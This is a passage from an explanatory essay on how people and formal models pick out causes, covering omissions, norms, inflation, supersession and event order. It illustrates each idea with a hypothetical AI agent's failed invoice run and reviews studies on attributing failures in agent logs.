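Even so, a developer shouldn't look only at omissions that broke a norm. The easiest repair might be to have the user approve every invoice, which no rule required. On McGrath's view the missing approval wasn't a cause, but adding that step could still prevent the next failure.

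### Experiments on omissions

Henne and colleagues tested whether people judge omissions the way McGrath predicts. In their first experiment, 58 people read about an invented team game in which a player, Zach, doesn't warn his teammate Harmon about an opponent, who then knocks Harmon out. When the rules let the two talk, 72% agreed that Zach's silence caused Harmon to go out. When the rules forbade it, only 24% agreed, although a warning would have helped just as much.

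But having no duty to act is different from being forbidden to act. The stranger is allowed to review the invoice, though nobody expects her to, so the second experiment is closer to her situation. In it, Janet is supposed to oil a machine, but neither she nor Kate does, and it breaks down. In one version Kate is Janet's backup, and in the other nobody expects Kate to do anything.

| Kate's role | Agreed that Janet's omission caused the breakdown | Agreed that Kate's omission caused it |
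|---|---|---|
| Backup (37 people) | 95% | 92% |
| No duty to oil the machine (28 people) | 96% | 21% |

People didn't see Janet as less of a cause when they also saw Kate as one, so they can accept several omissions as causes of the same outcome. About a fifth still called Kate's omission a cause when she had no duty, which suggests that the norm strongly affects people's judgments but doesn't fully determine them.

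A third test measured causal judgments indirectly, through memory. 136 people read a longer version of the story, which said that Kate's not oiling the machine "allowed" it to break down, and later had to recall the verb. 71% misremembered it as some form of "cause" when Kate was the backup, compared with 48% when she wasn't. The norm made a difference here too, but a much smaller one than in the direct question.

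Henne and colleagues also tried to test Beebee's claim that people confuse causes with explanations. They asked some of 148 students whether Kate's omission caused the breakdown and others whether the machine broke down because Kate didn't oil it. On a scale from 1 to 14, the average answers were 10.73 and 10.63. Beebee could accept this result, since people who confuse two ideas should give the same answer about both. The argument against her therefore depends on a second result, that students who did well on a short test of reflective thinking were no less likely to call the omission a cause. This counts against Beebee only if reflective people would have noticed the confusion, and Henne and colleagues acknowledge that such a negative result needs further study.

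A norm might also affect what people count as an omission. In *Omissions and expectations*, Willemsen (2018) ran four experiments on how people think about absent actions. In her example, you agree to meet your friend Pierre at a café, but neither he nor anyone else you know comes. Speakers of German, French, Italian and Polish call Pierre's absence an omission, but not the others'. Philosophers writing in English use "omission" for both. If ordinary speakers are right, the others omitted nothing and were never candidates for a cause. Willemsen notes that expectations don't always come from norms, since Pierre might just have mentioned that he would be there. Whether such expectations have the same effect was still an open question.

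According to *Much Ado About Nothing* (2021), recent psychological theories agree that people think about omissions through mental simulation, but disagree about what form it takes. In *A counterfactual simulation model of causation by omission* (2021), Gerstenberg and Stephan propose that expectations affect which missing action people imagine. In their model, people then use what they know of the situation to work out what would have happened. The more certain they are that the outcome would have been different, the more they judge the omission to be a cause. In three experiments with moving physical objects, both the physical situation and people's expectations affected their judgments.

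This account can include a review that might not have worked. If a review catches each error independently with probability 0.9, it would have caught both with probability 0.81. If it catches each with probability 0.5, it would have caught both with probability 0.25, and people should judge skipping it to be much less of a cause, even though the agent broke the same instruction in both cases.

People also tend to judge actions to be more causal than omissions, which psychologists call the action effect. One explanation is that people are more inclined to imagine an action not happening than to imagine an action nobody took. The invoice log shows that the agent sent the invoice but doesn't show the missing review, so a reader may wonder what would have happened if the agent hadn't sent it and never consider what a review would have changed. Sending the invoice could then seem the more important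 cause, though the failure depended equally on the missing review.

The explanation also predicts that an action should seem less causal than an omission when each of several factors was enough for the outcome. People who consider the alternative to the action see that the outcome would have happened anyway, but they may never consider the alternative to the omission. Experiments have found this reversal, which suggests that the action effect comes from which alternatives people consider and not from a belief that omissions can't be causes.

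### When the missing action would have failed

An omission can break a norm and still make no difference to the outcome. Early on 1 January 1966, three night-watchmen in London began vomiting after drinking tea, and at about eight o'clock they went to a hospital run by the Chelsea and Kensington Hospital Management Committee. The doctor on duty didn't see them. He told a nurse by telephone to send them home to see their own doctors. One of the men, Mr Barnett, died of arsenic poisoning about five hours later, and his widow sued for negligence.

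In *Barnett v Chelsea & Kensington Hospital Management Committee*, the court found that the hospital had breached its duty of care but was not liable for the death. Even if the hospital had admitted Barnett, he would have had little or no chance of receiving the antidote in time, so the doctor's omission failed the but-for test.

McGrath's definition gives the same answer, because the doctor was supposed to treat Barnett but treatment would not have prevented his death. An investigator should check both whether a rule required the missing action and whether that action would have worked. If the review tool had been down when the agent skipped the review, the agent would still have ignored its instructions, but following them would not have prevented the failure on this invoice.

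The Halpern–Pearl definitions can give a different answer from the court's here. Let V be 1 if the agent calls the review tool and gets an error because the tool is down, and 0 otherwise. In the recorded run V is 0, because the agent never called the tool. If we set R to 1 and let everything else follow, V becomes 1 and the wrong invoice still goes out. But the modified definition also allows us to set R to 1 while freezing V at 0. The review then works and F becomes 0, so skipping the review is a cause. The same thing happens in Barnett's case if the model has a variable for "the antidote came too late", which never happened because nobody tried to treat him.

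Freezing V seems wrong because the tool was already down, and the error message would only have revealed this. If the model instead has a variable for the outage and none for the error message, the review is still useless when the outage is frozen at its actual value, so skipping it isn't a cause. McGrath finds a similar case unclear. In it, Barry doesn't turn on a sprinkler that would have broken down before any water reached the plant. The court's answer is more useful for deciding what to repair, since getting this agent to call a tool that was down would have changed nothing.

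*Causation and Responsibility for Omissions* describes a related puzzle, in which people sometimes seem responsible for an outcome they couldn't have prevented when their actions led to it, but not when they only failed to act. The invoice run fits this pattern fairly well. The wrong address still looks like a fault, although correcting it alone wouldn't have helped. Skipping a review that couldn't have worked looks more like a fault in the agent's conduct than one that led to this outcome.

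### Finding an omission in a log

So far the skipped review has been numbered step 3 because the model includes it as a step. A real log would probably have no line for it. The log might show the agent writing a plan, looking up the address, working out the total and sending the invoice. An annotator who has to name one step must then assign the omission to a step the agent took.

| Line in the log | Reason to choose it | Correction |
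|---|---|---|
| The agent writes its plan | The plan left out the review | Add the review to the plan |
| The agent works out the total | The review should have come next | Insert a review after this line |
| The agent sends the invoice | This was the last chance to review it | Review the invoice before sending it |

These corrections are not equally reliable. The agent ran the review only half the time even though its instructions required it, so it might ignore a better plan too. A review inserted just before sending would certainly have prevented the failure. But if the sending step can only send or hold back the invoice, as discussed earlier under replacement actions, it can't be replaced with a review. A rule that picks the earliest decisive step would pick the plan, if omitting the review from the plan counts as a mistake. If separate agents did the planning, drafting and sending, the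 choice of step would also determine which agent was at fault.

In *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) count a step as erroneous if the agent makes something up, calls a tool wrongly, or "fails to handle a tool error" from an earlier step, which is an omission. They say an erroneous step contributes to the failure if nothing later corrects the mistake and the mistake helps cause the failure. Unlike Zhang and colleagues, they don't require that correcting the step alone would have made the run succeed.

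Suppose the agent calls the review tool, gets an error message and sends the invoice anyway. The sending step is then erroneous because it should have dealt with the error. If the agent never calls the tool, there is no error message to show that something had to happen next. The definition can still classify the wrong address as an erroneous tool call, but it has no category for a required call that the agent didn't make.

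Yeh and colleagues apply a similar rule to failed searches. They don't count failed attempts with different search terms as errors, because trying different terms is ordinary exploration. But if the agent repeats the same unsuccessful search, they mark every repetition after the first. The agent's fault is that it didn't try something else, and the annotators mark this omission at the steps the agent took instead. One omission can therefore add several erroneous steps to the label.

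An omission is also easier to place when it happens inside a step. *Defa* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that uses language models to trace how errors spread through a run. The method can flag a step as suspicious for leaving out a necessary operation. In one example, an agent retrieves a table of films at step 12, and at step 16 another agent compares two rankings but leaves out *Demon Slayer*. As a result, the answer at step 19 is five shared films instead of six. The method picks step 16, as the human annotators did.

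Step 16 was the obvious place to locate the omission because the agent should have included *Demon Slayer* in the comparison it made there. The omission also left a visible trace, since the agent put *Wonder Woman 1984* in the top ten although it was just below *Demon Slayer* in the table. The skipped review is harder to locate because the whole step is missing. Deng and colleagues' method checks whether a correct alternative was possible at each suspicious step and whether it would have saved the run. A review could meet both conditions at more than one line. The method then compares how directly each step explains the failure, so the choice again depends on a model's judgment.

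An annotator could instead record the missing action and the stretch of the log in which it would still have worked. For the missing review, that stretch runs from the finished draft to just before the agent sends the invoice. The plan comes earlier, so the annotator would label it separately if it was also a mistake. With only one labelled line, two annotators who notice the same missing review can seem to disagree because they chose different lines, and a method that finds it can score zero for naming a line other than the labelled one. Deng and colleagues also report how often their method comes within one or three steps of the label. This helps when the possible lines are close together, but not when the plan comes fifty steps before the agent sends the invoice.

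## Why do people pick one cause and treat the rest as background?

Most people pick out one cause of a failure without being told to, as an annotator must when choosing one line of a log. The formal definitions identify several causes, but if a manager asks why the wrong invoice went out, people don't usually list them all. They say that the agent skipped the review, or that it had the wrong address. They are unlikely to say that it sent the invoice, although the failure depended on that too.

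In their 1959 book on causation in the law, H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that ordinary speakers and judges distinguish causes from mere conditions. A mere condition is necessary for the outcome but normally present anyway, such as the oxygen in a burning house. A cause is a departure from the normal course of things, or a deliberate human act. What is normal varies from place to place. If oxygen leaks into part of a factory that is kept free of it and a fire starts, the oxygen is the cause. What is normal also varies with the person asking. A man's wife may say that parsnips gave him indigestion, while his doctor says it was his ulcer.

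The invoice agent sends every invoice it drafts, so on this view sending is a mere condition. If its instructions had allowed it only to draft invoices, sending would be the obvious cause of the same failure.

In 1986, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller offered a reason for this habit in their norm theory. An event brings alternatives to mind, and people find it easier to replace something abnormal with what normally happens than the reverse. Kahneman and Amos Tversky had earlier asked people about a man who died in a collision on an unusual route home. Readers tended to think he would have lived if only he had taken his usual route. They hardly ever imagined him reaching the crossing a few seconds later, which would also have saved him. If people find causes by imagining how things could have gone differently, they will think of changing the abnormal events first and may never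 consider the others.

### The missing pens

A rule can make an event abnormal even when the event is common. Knobe and Fraser (2008), in *Causal judgment and moral judgment*, told people about a receptionist who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them and professors are not, but both do, despite the receptionist's repeated reminders. One morning Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen. Later the receptionist needs to write down an important message and has no pens left.

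The problem depended equally on Professor Smith and the assistant, since one more pen would have been enough to take the message. But people agreed more strongly that Professor Smith caused the problem, with an average rating of 5.2 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2.8 for the assistant. Frequency can't explain the gap, because both professors and assistants usually took pens. Psychologists therefore use "normality" to cover both how usual an event is and how closely it follows a rule.

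Christopher Hitchcock and Knobe later found the same pattern with a machine that short-circuits if two wires touch the battery at the same time. One wire is supposed to touch the battery and the other isn't. People picked the wire that wasn't supposed to touch it as the cause of the short circuit.

### When the outcome needs both events, and when either is enough

The receptionist had a problem only because both pens were taken. Thomas Icard, Jonathan Kominsky and Knobe (2017) compared stories like this with stories where one event would have been enough. *Quantitative causal selection patterns in token causation* (Morris, Phillips and colleagues, 2019) describes one of the stories that needed both events. A professor will get new computers only if two committees approve her application. Both approve, and she gets the computers. In one version the budget committee almost always approves applications,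 and in the other it almost never does. People agreed more strongly that the budget committee's approval was the cause when that committee almost never approved applications, an effect called abnormal inflation.

The rare approval also makes the IT committee's approval seem less important, even though that committee did the same thing in both versions. Kominsky and colleagues found in 2015 that when an outcome needs two events and one is abnormal, people judge the normal one to be less of a cause. They called this supersession.

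If either committee could have approved the computers alone, people judge the stingier committee's approval to be less of a cause. This reversal of inflation is called abnormal deflation. Supersession disappeared in this case in these early studies.

If only the address on the invoice is wrong, the failure needs both the wrong address and the skipped review. If the agent nearly always runs the review, skipping it is unusual, so people will probably pick the skipped review as the cause and treat the address as background. If the address and the total are both wrong, either error is enough for the failure, and people will probably pick the error the agent makes more often.

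### One hundred versions of the same game

Most of these studies compared "almost always" with "almost never". Morris and colleagues instead varied the chance of each event from 10% to 100% in steps of 10, which made a hundred versions of their story. In it, Joe draws a ball from each of two boxes without looking. He wins a dollar if he gets a green ball from the first and a blue ball from the second, and he gets both. Across 999 people and 4,964 ratings, people judged the green ball to be more of a cause when green balls were rarer (inflation) and less of a cause when blue balls were rarer (supersession).

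Morris and colleagues also found that ratings changed suddenly when a draw became certain. From the other versions, they predicted an average rating between 0.41 and 0.44, on a scale from 0 to 1, for a green ball that was bound to come up. The actual average was 0.27. When the blue ball was certain instead, the green ball's average rating jumped to 0.70, compared with a prediction of about 0.54. This looks like Hart and Honoré's distinction, with the certain draw as a mere condition, though people still gave it some weight.

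For the invoice agent, this would mean that people pay little attention to the sending step because it happens every time. If the agent held back even one invoice in ten, people might name sending as the cause noticeably more often.

Certainty also had an effect that is harder to explain. The green ball's probability no longer affected its rating when the blue ball was certain, unless the green ball was certain too. When the green ball was certain, the blue ball's probability made almost no difference.

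A second experiment, with 1,013 people, changed the rule so that either ball won the dollar. People now judged the green ball less of a cause when it was rarer, as expected. They also judged it slightly less of a cause when blue balls were more common, a reversed supersession that the earlier studies hadn't found. This second effect was small and came mostly from games where the blue ball was certain, so Morris and colleagues advise caution about it.

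### Three models of the choice

Halpern and Hitchcock explain causal selection by adding a ranking to the Halpern–Pearl definition. As in Halpern's answer to the poisoned-coffee story, an event counts as a cause only if the imagined world that shows that the outcome depends on it is normal enough. Here, that means more normal than the actual world. Halpern and Hitchcock then rank causes by how normal those imagined worlds are, without assigning numbers.

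Icard, Kominsky and Knobe propose that people imagine alternatives at random, and imagine normal ones more often. Suppose someone is considering whether an event C was the cause. If she imagines C not happening, she asks whether it was necessary, keeping everything else as it actually was. If she imagines C happening, she asks whether it would have been enough, letting everything else vary. In the simplified form that Morris and colleagues use, C's score is

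P(C doesn't happen) × necessity + P(C happens) × sufficiency

where necessity is 1 or 0, and sufficiency is the chance that C would have led to the outcome.

Quillien and Lucas also assume that people imagine many alternative cases, but score an event by its correlation with the outcome across those cases. In each imagined case, every variable has a fixed probability, called stability, of keeping its actual value. Otherwise it takes a new value, chosen according to how common each value is. An event scores highly if the outcome tends to occur when the event does and not otherwise.

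We can work out all three for the invoice. Suppose for now that the total comes from the company's accounting software and is always right. The agent gets the address wrong 20% of the time and always sends the invoice, so a wrong invoice goes out exactly when the address is wrong and the agent skips the review. Both happened in the recorded run.

Suppose an agent skips 10% of its reviews. To score a skipped review with Icard and colleagues' formula, we imagine with probability 0.9 that the agent runs the review. The failure then disappears, so necessity is 1. With probability 0.1, we imagine that the agent skips it, which leads to a failure only if the address is also wrong. The address is wrong with probability 0.2, so sufficiency is 0.2. The score is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92. The wrong address scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82. For the correlations in the table, stability is 0, so we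 imagine every step afresh.

| Reviews skipped | Wrong address, Icard and colleagues | Skipped review, Icard and colleagues | Wrong address, correlation | Skipped review, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 90% | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.94 | 0.16 |

Both models predict that people will name the skipped review if the agent usually reviews, and the wrong address if it rarely does. In both models, the prediction switches when the agent skips 20% of its reviews, because skipping is then exactly as common as a wrong address. The first column of scores shows supersession, since the wrong address scores lower as skipped reviews become rarer, even though the agent is equally likely to get the address wrong in every row.

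If frequency alone decides what is normal, Halpern and Hitchcock's model gives the same order for the first and last rows. But when the agent skips 90% of its reviews, a world with a review is less normal than the actual one, so the model doesn't count the skipped review as a cause at all. This seems too strong, since running the review would certainly have prevented the failure.

These calculations leave out the agent's instructions, which require the review every time. For an agent that rarely reviews, skipping the review is usual but still abnormal in the sense that it breaks a rule. The models need a single probability that combines the habit and the rule, but they don't include a method for calculating it. The case of Professor Smith's pen suggests that a rule can outweigh a habit. If the instructions make people imagine a review more than 80% of the time, both numerical models predict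 that people will name the skipped review as the cause, even if this agent almost never ran one.

### When both errors are in the invoice

In the original run, the agent also miscalculated the total, as it does 25% of the time. Neither error is necessary, so under Icard and colleagues' formula each gets a score only when we imagine it happening. The wrong address scores its probability, 0.2, multiplied by the chance of a skipped review. The wrong total scores slightly more because it is more common, which is how the formula produces deflation. Halpern and Hitchcock's model doesn't distinguish between the errors, because the same imagined world, with both errors corrected, shows that the outcome depends on each.

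| Reviews skipped | Model | Wrong address | Wrong total | Skipped review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Icard and colleagues | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.94 |
| 10% | Correlation | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.61 |
| 90% | Icard and colleagues | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| 90% | Correlation | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.25 |

For an agent that rarely reviews, Icard and colleagues' formula still puts the skipped review first, because it was the only one of the three that was necessary. When stability is 0, the correlation model puts the wrong total first, because it ignores what actually happened, and across this agent's runs failure correlates more with errors than with skipped reviews. If each step instead keeps its recorded value half the time, the three scores are almost equal, at 0.44, 0.47 and 0.47. An experiment with this structure could therefore help decide between the models, but only if it also measured how closely people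 stick to what actually happened.

Morris and colleagues compared people's ratings with the predictions of several models, but not the correlation model, which came later. In the game that needed both balls, the scores from Icard and colleagues' formula had a correlation of 0.73 with people's average ratings. A much older measure, based on how much an event raised the probability of the outcome, did equally well. In the game where either ball was enough, the formula did best, with a correlation of 0.64.

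None of the models accounted for all the results when an event was certain. In the game that needed both balls, Icard and colleagues' formula correctly implies that inflation disappears when the other event is certain. But it also implies that supersession is strongest when the event being judged is certain, where Morris and colleagues found almost none.

### Naming several causes together

People can name more than one cause, as in "the invoice was wrong because the agent had the wrong address and skipped the review". *Plural Causes* (Konuk, Quillien and Mascarenhas, 2026) investigates whether people judge such a pair as a unit or combine their judgments of its parts.

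In the first experiment, a player draws one ball from each of three urns and wins if at least two are coloured. The chance of a coloured ball is 5% from the first urn, 50% from the second and 95% from the third. The player draws three coloured balls. The 356 people included in the analysis rated the 50% urn as the most important single cause, and the other two about equally. They also rated the pair of the 50% and 95% urns higher than the pair of the 50% and 5% urns. If people judged pairs by combining their opinions of single causes, they should have rated these two pairs about equally.

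The correlation model predicts this if we treat the pair as one event, because nearly all wins come from the 50% and 95% urns together. If we imagine redrawing from every urn, getting coloured balls from both has a correlation of 0.95 with winning, compared with 0.16 for the 5% and 50% urns. The necessity-and-sufficiency model of Icard and colleagues also ranks the more likely pair higher.

The second experiment had two purple urns and two orange urns, and the player won by getting two purple balls or two orange balls. In a round where all four balls were coloured, the 311 people rated pairs of the same colour at 7.02 out of 9 on average and mixed pairs at 4.90. Both models underestimated this difference. People seem to group events the way the winning rule does.

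For the original invoice run, this suggests that people would prefer "the wrong address and the skipped review" to "the wrong address and the wrong total". The first pair was enough for the failure, given that the agent always sends, but the second was not. The modified Halpern–Pearl definition instead counts the two errors, the wrong address and the wrong total, as a joint cause. It does not count either error paired with the skipped review, because the skipped review is already a cause alone.

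People didn't always rate longer explanations higher. In another round, the player got both purple balls but only one orange ball, which did nothing. All but 51 people gave the highest possible rating to the explanation that cited the purple pair, and adding the orange ball to an explanation lowered its rating.

The most surprising results came from rounds that the player lost. When all four balls were white, any loss was overdetermined, since one white ball of each colour would have been enough. People favoured the urns where a white ball was rarest, as if the loss had needed every white ball. Both models had predicted deflation, with people favouring the urns where a white ball was most likely.

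Konuk and colleagues suggest an explanation based on how people use plurals. "The boys didn't do their homework" usually means that none of them did, not that at least one didn't. Similarly, people who know the rule for winning may judge the causes of a loss by comparison with a situation where every ball was white, even though they know that fewer white balls could also lose the game. Adding this idea to the correlation model raised its correlation with people's ratings in the all-white round from −0.38 to 0.82. But Konuk and colleagues fitted the extra parameter to the same data, and they present the explanation as tentative.

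A failed agent run resembles these losing rounds, because developers usually write down what success requires rather than every way to fail. If a developer thinks "either error spoils an invoice", she should favour the more common error, the wrong total. If she thinks "an invoice needs the right address and the right total", the losing rounds suggest that she might favour the rarer one, the wrong address. The two descriptions are logically equivalent, so only her way of thinking about the run would differ.

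### Does "caused" mean "is accountable for"?

"Who caused the problem?" can ask what led to it or who is accountable for it. Jana Samland and Michael Waldmann (2016) argue that people in the pen experiment were answering the question about accountability. In their own experiments, people's answers depended on whether the agent knew about the norm and acted intentionally. Knowledge and intent affect how accountable someone is, but not what their action led to. Breaking a norm also affected judgments about the agents but not about the objects they used.

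Justin Sytsma, Jonathan Livengood and David Rose go further in *Two types of typicality* (2012). They think that when people say an agent caused something, they typically mean something closer to "is responsible for it". A professor who takes pens every week may seem more responsible for the shortage than one who took a pen once, so we should expect people to call him more of a cause. The models of causal selection imply the opposite when both pens were needed, because taking a pen is normal for him. Sytsma and colleagues report that the results from their own versions of the pen story went against the usual view. People might also blame an agent that always skips its reviews more than one that skipped a review once.

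Mark Alicke proposes that people first want to blame someone and then exaggerate that person's causal role. In his best-known study, a man crashes while speeding home to hide something from his parents, either an anniversary present or a vial of cocaine. People named the driver as the main cause more often when he wanted to hide cocaine, although he drove the same way in both versions. Knobe describes a broader family of such views, in which people's underlying ability to judge causes is purely scientific but other factors interfere with it. Knobe himself thinks norms are part of how people judge causes in the first place.

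Accountability and blame don't explain Joe's dollar very well. Drawing a green ball breaks no rule and winning harms nobody, yet the ball's rarity makes people judge it to be more or less of a cause, depending on whether the other ball was needed. The misplaced wire can't be accountable for anything either. Kominsky and Jonathan Phillips (2019) responded to the finding about objects with experiments in which the objects themselves malfunctioned. People then judged the objects to be more of a cause, just as they do with agents who act wrongly. Their judgments about causes also tracked their judgments about which alternatives were relevant.

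Accountability may still be part of the explanation for judgments about Professor Smith. In *The Pervasive Impact of Ignorance*, Kirfel and Phillips (2022) replicated and extended twelve studies of norm violations to test whether judgments of causation depend on the violation itself or on the agent's state of mind. As the title suggests, ignorance matters widely. Counterfactual models could account for this if people are less inclined to imagine an alternative to an innocent mistake, but that tendency would also need an explanation.

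If a developer asks reviewers only what caused the invoice failure, some may name a step that would have prevented it if done differently, while others may judge who was accountable. She can avoid much of this ambiguity by asking "Which step, done differently, would have prevented this?" if she wants to know about prevention, or "What did the agent do wrong?" if she wants to know about accountability.

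### What a listener can work out

Since people choose causes in regular ways, a listener can infer something about the situation from the cause a speaker names. Lara Kirfel, Icard and Tobias Gerstenberg tested this in *Inference from Explanation* (2022). In one experiment, people knew whether an outcome needed both events or only one, heard someone name a cause, and then judged how normal that cause was. In the other, they knew how normal the cause was and judged whether the outcome needed both events or only one. Their inferences were consistent with inflation and deflation, both for unusual events and for events that broke a rule.

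Suppose a new developer hears that an invoice was wrong "because the agent skipped the review". If she knows that a failure needs both an error and a skipped review, she can infer that this agent usually runs its reviews. If she knows instead that the agent rarely skips reviews, but not what the reviews do, the explanation suggests that the failure needed something else as well. If she hears that the invoice was wrong "because of the total", and knows that the address was also wrong and that either error alone was enough, she can infer that wrong totals are common.

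How much she learns depends on how reliably speakers follow the pattern. In the earlier case where only the address can be wrong, she might start out thinking it equally likely that the agent skips 10% or 90% of its reviews. If the speaker always names the cause with the higher score, she can be sure the agent skips 10% once she hears the skipped review named. If the speaker instead names each cause in proportion to its score under Icard and colleagues' formula, the speaker names the skipped review 53% of the time when the agent skips 10% of reviews and 22% of the time when it skips 90%. Hearing it named then raises her confidence that the agent usually reviews from 50% to 70%.

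A listener who hears that a skipped review caused a failure may wrongly infer that the agent usually runs one. The speaker may have named it because the instructions required a review, even though the agent almost never runs one. A failure report that names a step as the cause should therefore include how often the agent takes that step and whether a rule required it.

### Tests of language models

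Developers increasingly read explanations written by language models, and they can safely draw the same inferences from these only if the models pick causes as people do. Zhang, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning*, compared models with people on 1,093 short stories, each with a yes-or-no question about whether an event caused an outcome. The stories are taken or adapted from psychological experiments. One is a variant of the machine-oiling story from the previous section. Kate has no duty to oil the machine, but this time she notices that Janet has forgotten, and the recorded majority answer is that Kate's failure to oil it was a cause.

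Without help, nine models from 2023 to early 2025 matched the majority answer in 55% to 65% of the stories. Four people who each answered a sample of 100 stories averaged only 66%, because many of the original majorities were narrow. The two models trained to reason at length before answering did worst, at 55% and 57%.

Zhang, Cong and colleagues then gave the models a procedure based on theories of causation and causal selection. A model first works out which events were necessary or sufficient, which broke a norm and which were intentional. If an outcome needed several events, the model counts an event as the cause if it broke a norm or was intentional, much as inflation would suggest. Accuracy rose for every model, by 2 to 13 percentage points. These models are well behind current ones, so the scores are a poor guide to what a developer would get today.

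The comparison also measures a model's agreement with people across a mixture of stories, not whether the model shows inflation, deflation or supersession. Zhang, Cong and colleagues kept the norms and causal structure unchanged when they had a language model rewrite the stories. In 2023, Nie, Zhang and colleagues had collected stories from 24 papers and labelled the factors each one varied, including norm violations. Those labels come closer to separating the effects.

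*Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) compares more than 20 models with people on a different task, in which two causes can produce the same effect and the reader judges how likely one of them is. Most of the models gave more rule-like answers than people did. But the task tests how they infer whether a cause was present, not how they choose between causes known to be present. One could test selection directly by giving a model the hundred versions of Joe's game and checking whether its rating of the green ball changes when the boxes change.

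## Do people blame the first mistake or the last chance to prevent the failure?

The order of events also affects which cause people pick, even when the events are equally normal. In a story that Miller and Gunasegaram used in 1990, Jones and Cooper each toss a coin and win a prize if the coins match. Jones tosses heads first, then Cooper tosses tails, so neither wins. The loss depended equally on both tosses, but most people find it easier to imagine Cooper getting heads than Jones getting tails. They also expect Cooper to feel guiltier and Jones to blame Cooper. *The temporality effect in counterfactual thinking about what might have been* (Byrne, Segura and colleagues, 2000) describes the same pattern in a game where two players win by picking cards of the same colour.

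The wording of the rules matters too. If two players each pick a red or black card, the winning rules "exactly one player picks red" and "exactly one player picks black" are equivalent. But Walsh and Byrne (2004), in *Counterfactual thinking*, found that changing the description could produce the order effect or reverse it.

When each event leads to the next, people tend to pick the first event. Wells, Taylor and Turtle found this in 1987 with a story about a man delayed by one mishap after another on his way to a sale. When people imagined how he could have arrived in time, they tended to undo the first mishap. Removing the first event in a chain may remove the later ones too, whereas Jones's toss had no effect on Cooper's.

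An agent's run can contain both kinds of sequence. The agent usually reads the record of its earlier steps before choosing the next one, so any step could depend on those before it. In Shah's refund example, the decision to refund led to the refund and then to the polite confirmation, so we should expect people to blame the decision. But the invoice agent would probably have skipped the review whether or not the address was right. If the address is the only error, the failure would not have happened without both mistakes, and we should expect people to blame the skipped review, which came later.

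### Credit for changing the odds

*Crediting Causality* (Spellman, 1997) explains both patterns by proposing that people credit an event according to how much it changed the probability of the outcome, given what had already happened. The chance of matching coins is 0.5 before anyone tosses and still 0.5 after Jones gets heads. It falls to 0 when Cooper gets tails, so people credit the loss entirely to Cooper. In a chain, the first event often changes the probability most because the others tend to follow from it. Four experiments with college students supported the proposal for both kinds of sequence.

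In the first section, we calculated these changes for the original invoice run as drops in the chance of avoiding failure. The table shows how they depend on the agent's habits.

| Reviews skipped | Credit to wrong address | Credit to wrong total | Credit to skipped review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.06 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.30 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.54 | 0 | 0.10 |

The skipped review gets nearly all the blame if the agent usually reviews its invoices. If reviews are rare, most of the blame goes to the first error, because the invoice was almost certain to go out wrong after that error.

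Spellman also found that people's judgments depend on the order in which they learn about events. A developer who reads the log backwards finds the wrong total before the wrong address, and may blame the total just because they saw it first.

Probability can't be the whole explanation, though. *When contributions make a difference* (Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2012) cites a study by Mandel in which someone poisons a victim, who then dies in a car crash. People name the crash as the cause, although the poison had already made death certain. Similarly, if the agent had worked out the wrong total before looking up the address, and there was no review to catch it, the total would have made the failure certain, but the invoice would still have come back because of the address. The paper also cites a 2010 study by Hilton, McClure and Sutton, in which people preferred voluntary human actions to physical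 events as causes even when both changed the probability equally. That finding is about human actions and may not extend to AI agents. If people do see an agent's choices as voluntary, they may blame the agent for skipping a review more readily than they blame a database fault that supplied the wrong address.

In the first experiment, 41 people judged teams of three athletes who performed one after another. Each athlete scored between 0 and 10, and a team needed 15 points to qualify. When the first two scored a combined 4 points at most, the team could no longer qualify, whatever the third scored. If all three then had the same low score, the third received about 2 points less blame than the others on a 10-point scale. When the result was still open before the third athlete's turn, all three received almost equal blame.

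This fits Spellman's account, but people also blamed the third athlete more for a low score than for a high one, even when the team had already lost. Gerstenberg and Lagnado suggest that people consider whether a better performance would have mattered if the others had done better. In a second experiment, with 56 people, the athletes didn't know one another's scores, and the reduction in blame disappeared. The invoice agent likewise didn't know that the address was wrong when it miscalculated the total. People will probably still blame the agent for the wrong total, although Spellman's account treats that error as contributing nothing to the failure.

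### Why the latest event is easiest to change

Another explanation is that people more readily imagine recent events going differently. The philosopher Paul Henne and colleagues developed it in 2021 with five experiments and 5,507 participants. People favoured the later event as the cause when the outcome needed every event, as with the last basket in a basketball game, but favoured the earlier one when either event was enough. On this account, people in both cases mainly imagine the later event going differently, and they see that this would have changed the outcome only if the outcome needed that event. Asking people to imagine the earlier event going differently weakened the pattern.

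In *A counterfactual explanation for recency effects in double prevention scenarios*, Quillien, O'Neill and Henne added this idea to the correlation model from the previous section by letting stability, the chance that people leave an event unchanged in an imagined case, depend on order. They fitted the model to ratings of a story from Thanawala and Erb in which Anna puts a package on a conveyor belt, Brad turns on a scanner that would block it, and Clara unplugs the scanner. Different versions of the story presented these actions in different orders.

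The best-fitting stability was 0.92 for the first action, 0.71 for the second and 0.17 for the third. The model's predictions correlated at 0.88 with people's average ratings. A rival model, in which people rate recent events higher, correlated at 0.81, and a formal comparison favoured the first model only weakly.

These values come from a different story, so they only illustrate how much order could matter for an invoice agent that skips half its reviews. In the first two rows, the total comes from accounting software and is always right.

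| Errors in the invoice | Stability of steps 1, 2 and 3 | Wrong address | Wrong total | Skipped review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address only | 0 for each | 0.67 | – | 0.33 |
| Address only | 0.92, 0.71, 0.17 | 0.29 | – | 0.93 |
| Address and total | 0 for each | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Address and total | 0.92, 0.71, 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.98 |

When the invoice has only one error, the model that ignores order ranks the wrong address first because it is rarer than a skipped review. Adding order ranks the skipped review far above it. When there are two errors, adding order also ranks the wrong address above the wrong total, since either error alone was enough to cause the failure and the address error came earlier, but both score low. Someone who reads this log may therefore hardly consider the invoice errors once they have noticed the missing review.

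### One wrong after another

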